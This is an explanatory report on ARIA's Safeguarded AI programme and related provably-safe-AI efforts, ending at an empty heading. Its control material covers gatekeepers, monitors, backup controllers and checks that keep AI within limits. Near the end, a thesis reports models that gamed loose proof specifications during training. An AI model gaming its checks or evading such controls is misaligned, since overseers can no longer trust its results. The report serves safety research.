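# ARIA's Safeguarded AI theory cohort (TA1.1) and the allied efforts to build AI with proofs of safety

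## What is ARIA's TA1.1 cohort, and what is it meant to produce?

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is a British public body that funds speculative research. One of its programmes, Safeguarded AI, began in 2024 and has a budget of £59 million. It originally aimed to build AI systems whose safety people could prove mathematically rather than infer from tests. ARIA divides the programme into technical areas, and Technical Area 1.1 (TA1.1) funds the theory. The TA1.1 cohort consists of 22 projects, 16 of them at universities, on mathematical languages for describing an AI system and its surroundings, stating what the system may do, and proving that it stays within those limits.

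The work belongs to formal methods, which are techniques for stating precisely what a system must do and proving mathematically that it does so. Unlike a test, which runs a program on some inputs, a proof covers all of them. Researchers often write such proofs in a proof assistant, a program such as Lean that checks every step. Finding the proof is the hard part. Nora Ammann of ARIA reports in *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, a 2026 letter in SoTA Letters, that the seL4 microkernel, the core of an operating system, has 9,300 lines of code and took about 27 person-years to verify. That is roughly 340 lines per person per year. Checking a finished proof is easy and mechanical, so an untrusted AI can search for proofs while a small trusted program checks them.

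Other groups have related aims. The physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro propose "provably safe systems", which rely on proof-carrying code, software that comes with a machine-checkable proof that it meets its specification. Atlas Computing, a nonprofit, develops tools that help people specify and verify software with AI. The Beneficial AI Foundation, another nonprofit, works on vericoding, in which an AI writes a program and a proof that the program meets a given formal specification. University formal-methods groups developed many of the techniques these efforts use.

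### Guaranteed safe AI

The programme shares its basic vocabulary with *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024), a paper that David Dalrymple, the programme's first director, wrote with sixteen co-authors, including Tegmark, Omohundro and Ammann. The paper gives the name "guaranteed safe AI" to a family of approaches that seek quantitative safety guarantees from three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings. A specification states precisely which behaviour or outcomes are acceptable. A verifier establishes, in a form others can check, that the system meets the specification relative to the world model.

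A domestic water heater shows what each part does. Suppose a neural network decides when to run the burner, and the danger is a scald. The specification could be that in any year the chance of the water passing 60°C is at most one in 100,000. The world model, with invented numbers, is a handful of claims about the heater:

- While the burner is on, the water warms at some rate between 0 and 0.5°C a second. While it is off, the water does not warm.
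- A working thermometer reads within 1°C of the truth.
- The chance that the thermometer fails in a given year is at most one in 100,000.
- The network takes a reading every two seconds and can switch the burner only then.

The verifier first has to prove that the network turns the burner off for every input with a reading of 55°C or more, which can be very hard for a large network. The rest of the proof is arithmetic. If the burner is on after a check, the reading was below 55°C, so the water was below 56°C, and it can gain at most 1°C before the next check. Water that starts cold therefore stays below 57°C as long as the thermometer works, and the chance of passing 60°C is no greater than the chance that the thermometer fails. This argument, written out for a machine, is a certificate, meaning a mathematical object that shows a property holds and is easier to check than to find.

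The warming rate depends on how much hot water the household draws, and the model gives only a range for that rate, without probabilities. This is Knightian uncertainty, which no single probability can capture. Dalrymple and colleagues want world models to handle it alongside ordinary probability, partly to account for human behaviour. A model can list everything a person might do without predicting which they will do, and the proof must then hold in every case.

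Definition 3.1 of the paper sets three conditions for a guaranteed safe system. First, the specification must encode the level of risk that society accepts, ideally decided by collective deliberation. For the heater, someone with the authority to do so must choose the figure of one in 100,000. Second, the verifier must provide a quantitative guarantee that the system satisfies the specification with respect to the world model. This can be a full proof, a bound on the probability of failure, or a guarantee that an estimate converges with more computation. Third, the world model must cover all future effects relevant to the specification, erring on the side of caution where feasible.

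The third condition is the hardest to meet. If limescale makes the thermometer read 10°C low, the water can scald someone even though the heater proof is still valid.

To the objection that the world is too complex to model accurately enough, Dalrymple and colleagues answer that a guarantee can take the model's unreliability into account. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a property proved for n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in a thousand, that bound falls to about 37% after a thousand steps. They also argue that if an AI can reliably carry out complicated dangerous plans, then sufficiently accurate models of the world must be possible. This argument is weakened by the possibility that such a model might exist only inside a neural network that nobody can read, since the approach works best with a model that people can audit.

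### The task ARIA set in 2024

Engineers already write world models, but in incompatible languages. Circuit designers use differential equations. Logistics planners may use Petri nets, which are diagrams of tokens moving between places. Verification researchers often use Markov decision processes, in which each choice leads to outcomes with known probabilities. A proof about an electricity grid with a neural controller and a delivery schedule for spare parts might need all three at once.

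In April 2024, ARIA asked researchers for a common foundation. Its call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2024), describes the goal as "syntax" and formal semantics for languages that can express world models, probabilistic specifications, neural network controllers and proof certificates. The syntax consists of operations for building and combining descriptions, and data structures for storing them and tracking their versions. The formal semantics gives each description an exact mathematical meaning, which is needed to prove anything about it.

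ARIA wanted world models to combine three kinds of uncertainty: chance, nondeterminism (several things may happen, with no probabilities assigned) and partiality (a process may give no result). It suggested credal sets, which are convex sets of probability distributions, as a baseline for the first two. With a credal set, a modeller can say that the chance of rain is between 10% and 50% without being more specific. ARIA also wanted models of different kinds to compose, for example by running side by side, feeding outputs into each other, or switching as a system moves from one regime to another. Certificates should be able to establish inequalities between the probabilities of events at different times. For the heater, one such inequality is that the chance of scalding water tomorrow is no greater than the chance of a failed thermometer today plus one in a million.

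Two of the requirements concern practical use. The language should handle a neural network with 100 million parameters without treating it as a black box. A small change to one component should also require only a small change to the proof about the whole system, since otherwise the verifier would have to start over after every software update.

ARIA did not require any single team to solve all this. It asked each applicant to propose a problem "plausibly critical" to the whole, with success criteria formal enough to write in a proof assistant. ARIA thought part of the problem was that mathematical modelling was divided among groups unfamiliar with one another's abstractions. The results were then to come together in one dissertation-length document defining the languages for the rest of the programme. ARIA would select a single lead author for it during the first phase. ARIA compared the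 document to Edgar Codd's 1970 relational model, the theory behind SQL databases.

The budget was modest for that ambition. ARIA offered up to £3.5 million for the first year and estimated £1.9 million for a second phase from September 2025 to September 2026, a total of £5.4 million, or about 9% of the programme's £59 million. These are planning figures from the call, not actual spending. ARIA expected to make 10 to 16 awards and ended up with 22 projects. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* records a separate 2025 call that put £14.2 million towards software to implement the theory and let people use it.

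### The 22 projects

ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* project page lists the 22 projects without grouping them. They fall into four groups by approach, though several would fit in two.

The largest group uses category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies how things compose. It appeals here because circuits, Petri nets and flow charts can all count as diagrams of parts joined by rules, so one theory of composition might serve them all. David Jaz Myers of Topos Research UK leads *Double Categorical Systems Theory for Safeguarded AI*, and independent researcher Matteo Capucci leads a companion project on specification languages. Pawel Sobocinski in Tallinn works on a probabilistic logic of string diagrams, in which boxes stand for processes and wires for what passes between them.

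A second group starts from probabilistic programs, which make random choices as they run and so can themselves serve as world models. Sam Staton's project at Oxford applies categorical probability to safe AI. Vineet Rajani and Dominic Orchard at Kent develop type systems for quantitative analysis of probabilistic programs.

The certificate group is closest to working verification tools. Mirco Giacobbe in Birmingham studies supermartingale certificates, functions of a system's state whose expected value does not rise as the system runs. Alessandro Abate, who co-wrote the guaranteed safe AI paper, leads a project at Oxford on formally certifying AI agents. Radu Calinescu in York leads one on modelling and verifying systems that involve chance.

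Only two projects come from the study of learning and prediction. Vanessa Kosoy's *Learning-Theoretic AI Safety* is part of a line of research on what one can prove about learning agents. Fernando Rosas at Sussex builds world models at several scales using computational mechanics, a framework for finding the simplest set of states that suffices to predict a process.

| Approach | Active in August 2026 | Closed |
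|---|---|---|
| Category theory and diagrams | Myers; Capucci; Bonchi; Corfield; Hadzihasanovic; Sobocinski; Gambino | Zanasi; Master and Mihejevs |
| Probabilistic programs and processes | Staton; Rajani and Orchard; Kavvos | Kammar; Yoshida; Silva |
| Certificates and verification | Abate; Calinescu; Komendantskaya and Atkey; Giacobbe | Gogioso |
| Learning and prediction | Rosas | Kosoy |

The seven closures look like the ordinary end of the first funding phase, which ARIA had scheduled for September 2025. A copy of ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page from 6 November 2025, three weeks before ARIA announced its change of direction, already listed the same seven as closed.

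### The gatekeeper plan

In the original plan, the cohort's languages were the first stage of a much larger project. ARIA wanted to use advanced AI to build a "gatekeeper", a system that would keep other AI agents within agreed limits for a particular job. ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024) gives balancing electricity grids and optimising clinical trials as examples of such jobs.

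Experts and AI assistants would first write a world model and a specification for a given task in the TA1.1 languages. Specially trained AI systems would then propose controllers and search for proofs that the controllers met the specification. In operation, a monitor would compare events with the world model, and a backup controller with its own safety proof would take over if the main one was heading toward an unsafe state. ARIA reserved £18 million for a single nonprofit to do the machine learning.

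The political ambition was even larger. In *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 programme thesis, Ammann recalls that the first version aimed to build a consensus that powerful AI should be used only through gatekeepers. In 2024 ARIA also imagined a worldwide network of safeguarding systems that would check one another and every other AI against a combined model of the processes humans need to survive.

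### The change of direction

By late November 2025, shortly before applications for the £18 million were due to close, ARIA had dropped the machine-learning area. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, dated 28 November 2025, Dalrymple said that every frontier model of the previous twelve months had been more capable than he expected. He thought it more likely than not that ARIA would find no team worth the £18 million, because general-purpose models would soon have most of the necessary skills. ARIA moved the money to the tools in Technical Area 1 and widened their purpose beyond controlling physical equipment to include verifying software and hardware. Dalrymple's favoured demonstration was a formally verified firewall for infrastructure such as power grids and water systems.

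ARIA then dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems. The round was meant to demonstrate a much safer way of deploying AI than a general-purpose chat service. The plan had allowed for the possibility that developers would keep high-risk AI off the open market, but according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* overview page, they did not. This is more damaging to the gatekeeper than better models making the £18 million unnecessary, because anyone who dislikes a gatekeeper's limits can use a dangerous model without one. Ammann adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme would concentrate on making society more resilient.

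Between that interview and the new thesis, Dalrymple chose to become technical adviser, and Ammann, who had worked on the programme since before its launch, succeeded him as director. ARIA said the contracts, funding and objectives of the Technical Area 1 teams would stay the same.

Cybersecurity became the first application. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a call for proposals dated 20 May, offered £20 million to teams that would use AI to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs. Work runs in eight-week cycles, with six weeks of building and proving, one week in which an independent "red team" attacks the result, and one week to review it and choose the next target. ARIA argues that AI has made attacks cheaper and that patching vulnerabilities one at a time cannot keep up, whereas a proof can rule out a whole class of them. It limits this claim to attacks that work purely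 through code, which it estimates account for 30–40% of the cost of cyberattacks, and excludes phishing and misconfigured systems.

As evidence that AI can now produce the proofs, ARIA cites a 2025 vericoding benchmark of 12,504 specifications. Off-the-shelf models produced verified programs for 82% of the tasks in the language Dafny, 44% in Verus/Rust and 27% in Lean. These scores are for 2025 models, and they measure proof against a specification that someone else has already written. They don't measure whether the specification captures what users need, which is partly why ARIA hired the red team.

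By the autumn of 2026 ARIA was funding eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million, somewhat more than it had first offered. Their aims range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. On 3 December ARIA was still inviting proposals on its *Safeguarded AI* funding page.

### The cohort's output so far

The new direction keeps the cohort's assignment the same but makes the rest of the programme less dependent on it. ARIA wrote that it began with TA1.1 in 2024 because most of the programme's thesis depended on progress there. The cybersecurity teams are to verify the most ambitious systems they can with existing tools, which for ordinary software include Lean, Dafny and other mature options. The cohort's languages matter more for the later applications that Ammann describes, which combine software with physical processes, chance and neural networks.

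The goal in her thesis is still a reference definition, with a more open commitment to category theory as the way to reach it. The common language should cover continuous and even infinite-dimensional systems, and allow for both Bayesian and Knightian uncertainty. In August 2026 ARIA still described the dissertation-length definition as the intended output.

The clearest published sign of convergence is a smaller one, an April 2026 paper by Capucci and Myers in the thesis's reading list. It is about Lyapunov functions, energy-like quantities that engineers use to prove that a system settles down, and how to assemble such a proof for a whole system from assumptions and guarantees about its parts. ARIA sought this kind of composition in its 2024 call. The paper joins two of the 22 projects, both from the category-theory group. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

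## How does the cohort's approach differ from Tegmark and Omohundro's "provably safe systems"?

The TA1.1 cohort accepts neural networks and uncertain models of the world, and looks for mathematics that can handle both. *Provably Safe Systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) instead proposes rebuilding software and hardware so that exact proofs become possible. Powerful computers would run only AI programs that come with a proof of their own safety. Tegmark and Omohundro describe this in their subtitle as "the only path to controllable AGI", where AGI (artificial general intelligence) is roughly AI that can do most things people can.

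Tegmark and Omohundro later co-authored Dalrymple and colleagues' 2024 paper on guaranteed safe AI, which lists their 2023 proposal among the central examples of this family of approaches. The two programmes therefore have much in common. They differ mainly in what they aim to prove and how strong a guarantee they expect a proof to give.

### Proof-carrying code and the hardware that checks it

The 2023 proposal is built around "provably compliant systems", meaning any hardware, software or social arrangements that provably meet a formal specification. For software this means proof-carrying code, which George Necula introduced in a 1998 thesis. Early uses concerned modest properties such as type safety, which rules out operations on the wrong kind of data. Tegmark and Omohundro want to extend the proofs to requirements such as an AI never lying or never escaping human control.

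Safe code is little help if an attacker can run other code on the same machine, so the plan also requires "provably compliant hardware", such as a graphics processor (GPU) that runs only proof-carrying code. A "provable contract" is secure hardware that checks a formal specification before it lets a device act. It generalises the smart contract, a program that a blockchain executes automatically. A "provable meta-contract" governs how people create and change other contracts, for example by setting the voting procedure for an update. At the highest level, a meta-contract might encode basic human values, though the paper does not provide one.

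The path has three steps:

1. Use AI to discover algorithms and knowledge.
2. Use AI to turn them into proof-carrying code.
3. Create a global industry standard for hardware and operating systems that run only code with a proof of compliance, under specifications as strict as the risk requires.

Nuclear weapons and biohazard laboratories come first, followed by GPUs, the factories that make them and their supply chains.

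The paper's worked example is a terrorist attack in which a group uses AGI to design a virus, pays a laboratory to synthesise its DNA, and releases it from drones. Under the plan, the design software would release only sequences that were provably safe for humans. Data-centre GPUs would not run uncertified design software, and chip factories would not sell GPUs without the checks built in. The DNA synthesiser and the drones would each require a proof before operating. An attacker who got past one check would still face the others.

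Like ARIA, Tegmark and Omohundro would let an untrusted AI write both the code and the proof, but not the proof checker. A proof is a string of symbols, so the number of candidate proofs grows exponentially with length, while the time to check one grows only in proportion to its length. A checker for Metamath, a language for formal proofs, takes about 300 lines of Python, which a person can read in full.

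They expect AI to shorten the search by splitting proofs into parts. Suppose a proof involves 40 yes-or-no choices. A blind search would check up to 2⁴⁰ candidates, about a trillion. If the proof splits into two independent halves of 20 choices each, the maximum falls to about two million.

The checker catches false proofs, but it cannot detect what is missing from a specification. Humans therefore stay in charge of the specification, and AI helps them look for gaps.

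### Networks that learn but do not run

Tegmark and Omohundro expect that most of the powerful programs people deploy will not be neural networks, whose inner workings look too messy to verify. They concede that this is controversial, but argue that networks are exceptional mainly at learning, because training can improve millions of parameters in small steps. A trained network is just one way of running a computation in parallel, and ordinary software with the same algorithm should run about as fast.

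A language model can write that software directly, or a second AI can extract the algorithm from a trained network. Extraction depends on mechanistic interpretability, the study of how networks compute their outputs.

Tegmark (2023) described a small success with extraction in a talk that December, *Provably Safe AI*. He and Ziming Liu trained a network to add binary numbers. An automated tool recovered the method as Python code, and they proved in the verification language Dafny that the code adds all numbers correctly, including those absent from the training data. Addition is close to the easiest case, since the algorithm is short and everyone agrees on the specification. Nobody has a formal specification for recognising a pedestrian in a photograph, so there is nothing to prove such a program against.

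In a later talk of the same name, *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2025) turned the expectation into a recommendation. He argued that developers should not deploy their most powerful networks, but should have them learn and then export what they have learned as formally verified code. He said that if the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio worked out a new way to fly a rocket to the space station, people would not send him along to steer, but would ask him to write down the algorithm and then verify it.

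Tegmark also conjectured that the more intelligent a network is, the larger the share of its knowledge it can turn into code. His only support for this in the talk was that cats cannot code at all, while people can code a modest part of what they know. If he is right, the method will work better as AI gets more dangerous. The 2023 paper treated the same relationship as a worry, because perhaps only an AGI can turn its own knowledge into code, and by then it may be too late.

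Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, doubts that this could replace general AI. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he predicted that explicit software will not beat machine learning at the things machine learning does best, so developers who avoid neural networks would lose to those who use them. He also thinks AI that only answers questions would not stay limited to that role, because a user can turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking it for the best next action and feeding the answer to a robot.

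Omohundro answered him in the comments under Nora Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). He wrote that there is no need to eliminate machine learning. A large model can compute solutions by any method, provided it delivers each one with a proof that it meets the specification. A gatekeeper checks the proof before the solution can affect the world.

The 2023 paper already contained two plans. One is to prove things about the program, and the other is to prove things about each action the program recommends. Tegmark's recent talk is about the first plan and Omohundro's comment is about the second. The second plan is much closer to ARIA's original gatekeeper.

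### The "only path" argument

The claim that nothing else will do rests on Gödel's completeness theorem for first-order logic. In logic, a "model" of a list of axioms T is any structure in which all the axioms hold, which is a different sense of the word from "world model". According to the theorem, if a statement φ is true in every model of T, then φ has a proof from T. So if φ has no proof from T, it is false in at least one model of T.

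Tegmark and Omohundro apply this to computers. Even the largest computer has only finitely many states, so if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it. A sufficiently powerful AGI may find that way, and a malicious one will use it. They conclude that humanity needs technology that can be proven safe.

The argument combines three claims that need separate support: a proof exists, someone can find it, and the system it describes matches the real one.

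The existence claim is correct for a finite machine with a complete description, and it hardly needs Gödel's completeness theorem. A list of every state the machine can reach either proves the machine safe or includes an unsafe state, in which case the route to that state is an attack. The claim can fail for programs that work with unlimited whole numbers. Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that any reasonable set of axioms leaves some true statements about these numbers without a proof. Such a statement is false only in structures containing "numbers" that no computer could ever count to, so a missing proof would not mean there is a real attack.

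A proof can exist and still be too hard to find. A machine with just 300 bits of memory has 2³⁰⁰ possible states, about 2 × 10⁹⁰, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The completeness theorem sets no limit on the length of the shortest proof. A system can therefore be safe even though nobody will ever write down the proof, and a malicious AGI could search forever for an attack on it without finding one.

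Tegmark and Omohundro accept that infrastructure could be safe without anyone holding a proof, but they argue that people would then have to rely on beliefs and evidence, which an adversary can manipulate. This is a good reason to want proofs, but it shows that proof is the only path to certainty, which is a weaker claim than that proof is the only path to safety. The practical way to make proofs easier to find is to design systems whose proofs are short. Good programmers already do something similar when they divide a program into parts and have an argument for why each part works.

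The weakest part of a safety proof is its match with the physical world. The 2023 paper describes an attack that hides a capacitor in a chip. A rare instruction charges the capacitor, which eventually opens a back door. A proof about the chip's intended logic would miss this because that logic doesn't include the capacitor. Dalrymple and colleagues also point out that attackers have broken formally verified systems through the physical properties of their hardware.

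The 2023 paper lists bounding the error between a device and its mathematical description as an open challenge. When Tegmark spoke of making harm impossible "according to the laws of physics", he was describing what would follow if someone solved that problem.

Logic does not rule out provably safe systems either. Haider's *The Impossibility of AI Containment* argues from incompleteness, incomputability and related limits that people cannot completely control advanced AI, where complete control includes predicting everything the AI does. Incomputability does mean that no single method can decide the safety of every possible program. It does not stop engineers from proving one chosen property of one program that they designed with the proof in mind, which is all that proof-carrying code requires.

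### Point by point against TA1.1

TA1.1 keeps the neural network because the systems ARIA wants to verify contain neural controllers, as Ammann's 2026 programme thesis notes. Dalrymple and colleagues take no position on how developers produce the AI, and treat replacing networks with verifiable software as a complementary approach.

They also give a reason to work on the world model instead. The rules of chess are much simpler than any program that plays chess well, so it may be easier to build a readable model of the game than a readable player. The 2023 proposal depends more on making the player readable. Which is easier probably varies by domain, and the 2024 paper leaves it as an empirical question.

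The drawback of keeping the network is that somebody may have to verify it. Hatfield-Dodds considers even a model with a few billion parameters far beyond the reach of verification tools. ARIA's 2024 target was smaller, at 100 million parameters. Omohundro agrees that direct verification is unlikely to be practical for transformers, the networks behind today's language models.

In her 2025 response, Ammann suggests avoiding the problem with a black-box simplex architecture, in which an advanced controller runs only while a simpler, trusted controller could still bring the system back to safety. For the water heater, a few lines of ordinary code could cut off the burner whenever the thermometer reads above 58°C. At a reading of 58°C, the water is at most 59°C, and it can gain at most 1°C before the next reading. As long as the thermometer works, the water cannot pass 60°C whatever the network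 does, so nobody has to prove anything about the network.

The second difference is the strength of the guarantee. The 2023 paper mostly argues from an absolute claim, that no AI, however intelligent, can do what is provably impossible. Probability bounds appear only among the challenge problems at the end. They are central to TA1.1, and a typical specification in Ammann's thesis limits how likely a harmful outcome is compared with doing nothing. The two approaches are closer on policy. In his 2023 talk, Tegmark proposed banning AGI without "quantitative safety bounds at least", which a TA1.1 certificate could provide.

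Absolute guarantees appeal to people who worry about adversaries. A failure rate of one in a million is reassuring when inputs arrive at random, but not when an attacker can find the bad input and send it every time. TA1.1 can assign a probability to a thermometer failure while treating an attacker's choice as Knightian uncertainty, which has no assigned probability, so that the bound has to hold whatever the attacker does.

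TA1.1 uses the same methods to handle uncertainty about the world model itself, allowing ranges where exact values are unknown. Tegmark and Omohundro write that formal systems can precisely model physical, digital and even social systems, and they hope to build up from physics through a hierarchy of approximations. Dalrymple and colleagues list this as a very ambitious option. They note that physics alone could not show whether a molecule is toxic, because the answer also depends on facts about human cells.

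Finally, the two approaches differ in who has to take part. Tegmark and Omohundro would require every provider of sufficiently powerful hardware to block code without a proof. They compare this to drug regulation, but with enforcement built into the chip. TA1.1's languages, by contrast, are for one application at a time, such as an electricity grid or a clinical trial. Ammann expects generality to come from reusing the workflow in many narrow applications.

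### Objections and replies

Most of the objections apply to both programmes. Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs work on symbols, while physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of symbolic rules. In his example, engineers proved that the Perseverance Mars lander's onboard software was free of certain faults, but nobody proved that the landing would succeed.

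Ammann replies that a model can be incomplete and still be sound, meaning that everything it implies is true. A model that only places a temperature somewhere below 50 degrees can still support a proof that nothing boils. She also mentions a table-tennis robot from Google DeepMind that beats most human players, although it was trained in a simulation that approximates the soft rubber of the bat with three extra springs. As she acknowledges, the approximation has no certified error bound, so the example shows that a simple model can be useful, but not that it can be sound.

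Ammann's second line of defence is a monitor with a backup controller, as in ARIA's gatekeeper plan. Hatfield-Dodds objected that monitoring would be pointless if there really were a guarantee. That objection seems hasty, because the guarantee depends on the model being right, and the monitor checks whether it is. The more serious problem is that a monitor helps only when there is time to recover, so it is better suited to a power grid drifting out of balance than to a laboratory that has already shipped a virus.

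Dickson also asks how anyone can know that the machine in front of them is the one the proof describes. Ammann's answer is cryptographic authentication on tamper-resistant hardware, which is close to what the 2023 paper calls provably compliant hardware. On this point, ARIA's approach needs something like Tegmark and Omohundro's. In her 2026 thesis, Ammann lists the problem of showing that a proof belongs to a particular system among those that require further work.

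A second group of objections concerns specifications, because "harm" has no agreed formal definition. Tegmark and Omohundro propose starting with properties that are easy to state, such as that nobody can access a computer without valid credentials. Even this leaves gaps, since a thief with a stolen password has valid credentials. Ammann would specify which states a particular system must avoid, and thinks the approach doesn't suit chatbots because language is too open-ended.

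DNA synthesis shows how much the difficulty of a proof depends on the specification. Hatfield-Dodds said that proving a sequence safe for humans would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Omohundro replied, in the same comment on Ammann's post, that he and Tegmark had meant something simpler, in which a biosafety board would approve a list of sequences and the proof would show only that the machine cannot make anything else. The 2023 text reads as more ambitious. A list makes the engineering far easier, but the board still has to judge each new sequence using ordinary biology, and researchers have to wait while it does.

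Ammann would keep the biology but simplify it. To show that a virus cannot infect people, one could check each of its proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells, and reject the sequence if any pair might let the virus in. The test would also block some useful gene therapies, and she says that the wider defence she would build on it is too hard for now. Dalrymple and colleagues want screening to stop toxic chemicals as well, but this test checks only for viral entry, so a gene for a toxin could pass it.

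Hatfield-Dodds says that in such replies, advocates point to closed, well-understood domains when arguing that the method is feasible, and to the dangers of general AI when arguing that it is important. He called the agenda "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration. Another commenter thought this unfair because the 2024 paper was less than a year old and ARIA was already funding projects that would serve as tests. The complaint about scope is harder to answer, because Ammann's target includes AI that can manipulate people, and nobody in the exchange offered a sound model of human psychology.

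Dickson and Ammann also differ on whether AI can help soon enough. Dickson expects AI to help with proofs, but he thinks the main bottleneck is modelling and specification, and that any AI able to help with those may already be too dangerous. Ammann expects narrower assistants to draft models and produce counterexamples for human experts to review. Her 2026 thesis partly supports his diagnosis: as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people must still audit.

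The two programmes differ most in how they answer the objection about adoption. A hardware standard protects everyone only if nearly all powerful chips comply. Tegmark and Omohundro think the effort is worth spending a great deal on, and ask whether human survival justifies $1 trillion or $50 trillion, when the world economy is about $105 trillion. They also suggest GPUs that stop working without a steady supply of digital tokens, so that a regulator could shut AI systems down.

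None of this applies to chips people already own. Omohundro has since acknowledged that models small enough for a phone may be able to cause harm, which makes control through data centres less effective. He proposes putting gatekeepers on the things an AI might attack, such as DNA synthesisers. ARIA's projects can start without a global agreement, since a verified grid controller is useful to its operator whatever other countries do. But such a controller doesn't restrain an unverified AI running somewhere else.

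## What do Atlas Computing and the Beneficial AI Foundation build, and where does it meet ARIA's work?

Verified software benefits whoever runs it, even if nobody else adopts the method. Atlas Computing and the Beneficial AI Foundation (BAIF) both rely on this advantage, and ARIA's move into cybersecurity has brought its work much closer to theirs.

### Atlas Computing

Atlas started in October 2023 with two staff, chief executive Evan Miyazono and software lead Daniel Windham. It raised nearly $1 million, mostly from the philanthropic Survival and Flourishing Fund and the technology company Protocol Labs. Miyazono had led research at Protocol Labs and worked closely with Dalrymple there. His profile on the website of Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropy, lists the Open Agency Architecture proposal among the projects he directed. Open Agency Architecture was an earlier name for the plan behind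 Safeguarded AI.

In April 2024, Atlas Computing said its work complemented ARIA's and that it had received no ARIA funding. ARIA would use physical systems such as the electricity grid to answer basic questions about models, specifications and proofs. Atlas would apply the same architecture to tools that did not depend on ARIA's results. Atlas hoped that by the time ARIA finished, it would have learned how to make such tools usable and how to get institutions to adopt them.

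Atlas proposed a workflow in which a user writes down minimum safety requirements and examines them with conventional software. An AI then produces solutions with checkable evidence that the solutions meet those requirements. Atlas planned to start with two projects.

The first was a set of AI tools to turn plain language or old code into formal specifications, and then generate programs and proofs from them. Atlas was working with the Topos Institute, whose UK arm leads a TA1.1 project, to define the first problems. Schmidt Sciences lists a related Atlas tool for generating, reviewing and validating specifications. Review matters because a specification derived from old code can copy the code's bugs, and a proof would then guarantee that the new program has the same bugs.

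The second project was a competition to forecast toxicity, modelled on CASP, a long-running contest in predicting protein structures. Atlas thought a list of measurable biological effects could serve as a specification language for chemicals. This was the closest Atlas came to ARIA's world models. Dalrymple and colleagues noted that physics alone cannot show whether a molecule is toxic, and the competition addressed that gap.

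In August 2025, Atlas Computing announced a change of direction. It would identify important, neglected problems related to powerful AI and help specialists start work on them. Miyazono became a research fellow at Convergent Research, a nonprofit that supports focused research organisations, and expected to do much of his formal-verification work there. By November, Atlas had published a list of organisations it thought someone should create (Miyazono, 2025, *Atlas Computing updates*).

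That February, Miyazono (2026) wrote in *Atlas Computing updates* that Atlas would go further by designing the organisations itself and recruiting people to run them. It was still raising money and hiring for this. Its starting points included about 20 cybersecurity problems and others in biosecurity and the protection of AI model weights.

Atlas's clearest remaining link to formal methods is CSLib, a library intended to express all of undergraduate computer science in Lean. Mathematicians already have a similar library, Mathlib, which has more than 270,000 theorems. Without an equivalent for computing, each verification project has to define basic concepts again before it can prove anything about a program. Alexandre Rademaker, a formal-methods researcher at Atlas, is CSLib's technical lead and has started a project to formalise Amazon Web Services' library for arithmetic on very large numbers.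 Atlas does not control CSLib, whose steering committee members come from Amazon, Google DeepMind, Stanford and other institutions.

### The vericoding benchmark

Tegmark co-founded BAIF with Meia Chita-Tegmark, a researcher at Tufts University, according to Ground News' *BAIF Launches 'Signal Shot' to Verify Signal Protocol Using AI*. The success rates that ARIA cites as evidence for AI-written proofs come from a benchmark that BAIF and MIT released in September 2025.

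In one task, a model must write and verify a program that adds two binary numbers stored as lists of bits. The specification requires the output to be a valid list of bits whose value equals the sum of the two input values, but the model can choose any method.

*A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) presents 12,504 specifications, 6,174 of them new, drawn from existing verification benchmarks, programming exercises and documentation for numerical libraries. The team removed any programs and proofs that came with the material, and used language models to translate specifications between Dafny, Lean and Verus, a verifier for Rust code.

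They then tested nine off-the-shelf models. Each model had five attempts at most of the tasks and received the checker's error messages after a failure. A script rejected known tricks, such as Lean's "sorry", a placeholder for a missing proof.

| Language | Specifications | Tasks in the main test | Best single model | Solved by at least one of nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 3,029 | 2,334 | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 82.2% |
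| Verus/Rust | 2,334 | 2,166 | 30.9% (GPT-5) | 44.3% |
| Lean | 7,141 | 2,361 | 17.9% (GPT-5) | 26.8% |

ARIA quotes the rates in the last column, so someone using a single model would have done considerably worse. The Lean rate excludes 4,006 tasks with weaker specifications, of which the nine models together solved 42%.

Dafny was easiest partly because it uses an automatic solver for routine logic and treats whole numbers as unlimited in size. Verus also uses a solver, but its proofs must show that numbers fit in the computer memory set aside for them. Arithmetic on very large numbers, which cryptography needs, was much harder in every language. The share of these tasks solved by at least one model was 48% in Dafny, 13% in Lean and 5% in Verus.

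Bursuc and colleagues inspected a random sample of the successes by hand and found that about 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations. The proofs in roughly a quarter of the sample were therefore valid but didn't establish what the original task required.

Training a model on such tasks can teach it to look for weak specifications. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, a master's thesis that Tegmark supervised, Tan (2026) rewarded models whenever Dafny accepted their work. The success rate rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, but the models had partly learned to satisfy loose specifications without solving the intended problem. After Tan removed the faulty tasks and let models revise their answers, training raised the rate from 9.7% to a more believable 31.1%.

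The 2025 scores are now a poor guide to what AI can do. Tan raised the success rate on a small sample of the benchmark's Lean tasks from 46% to 69% by splitting proofs into parts and revising failed ones, though results on so small a sample are not comparable with those on the full set. Progress on real software has been more striking. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that in October 2026 Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

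### Signal Shot

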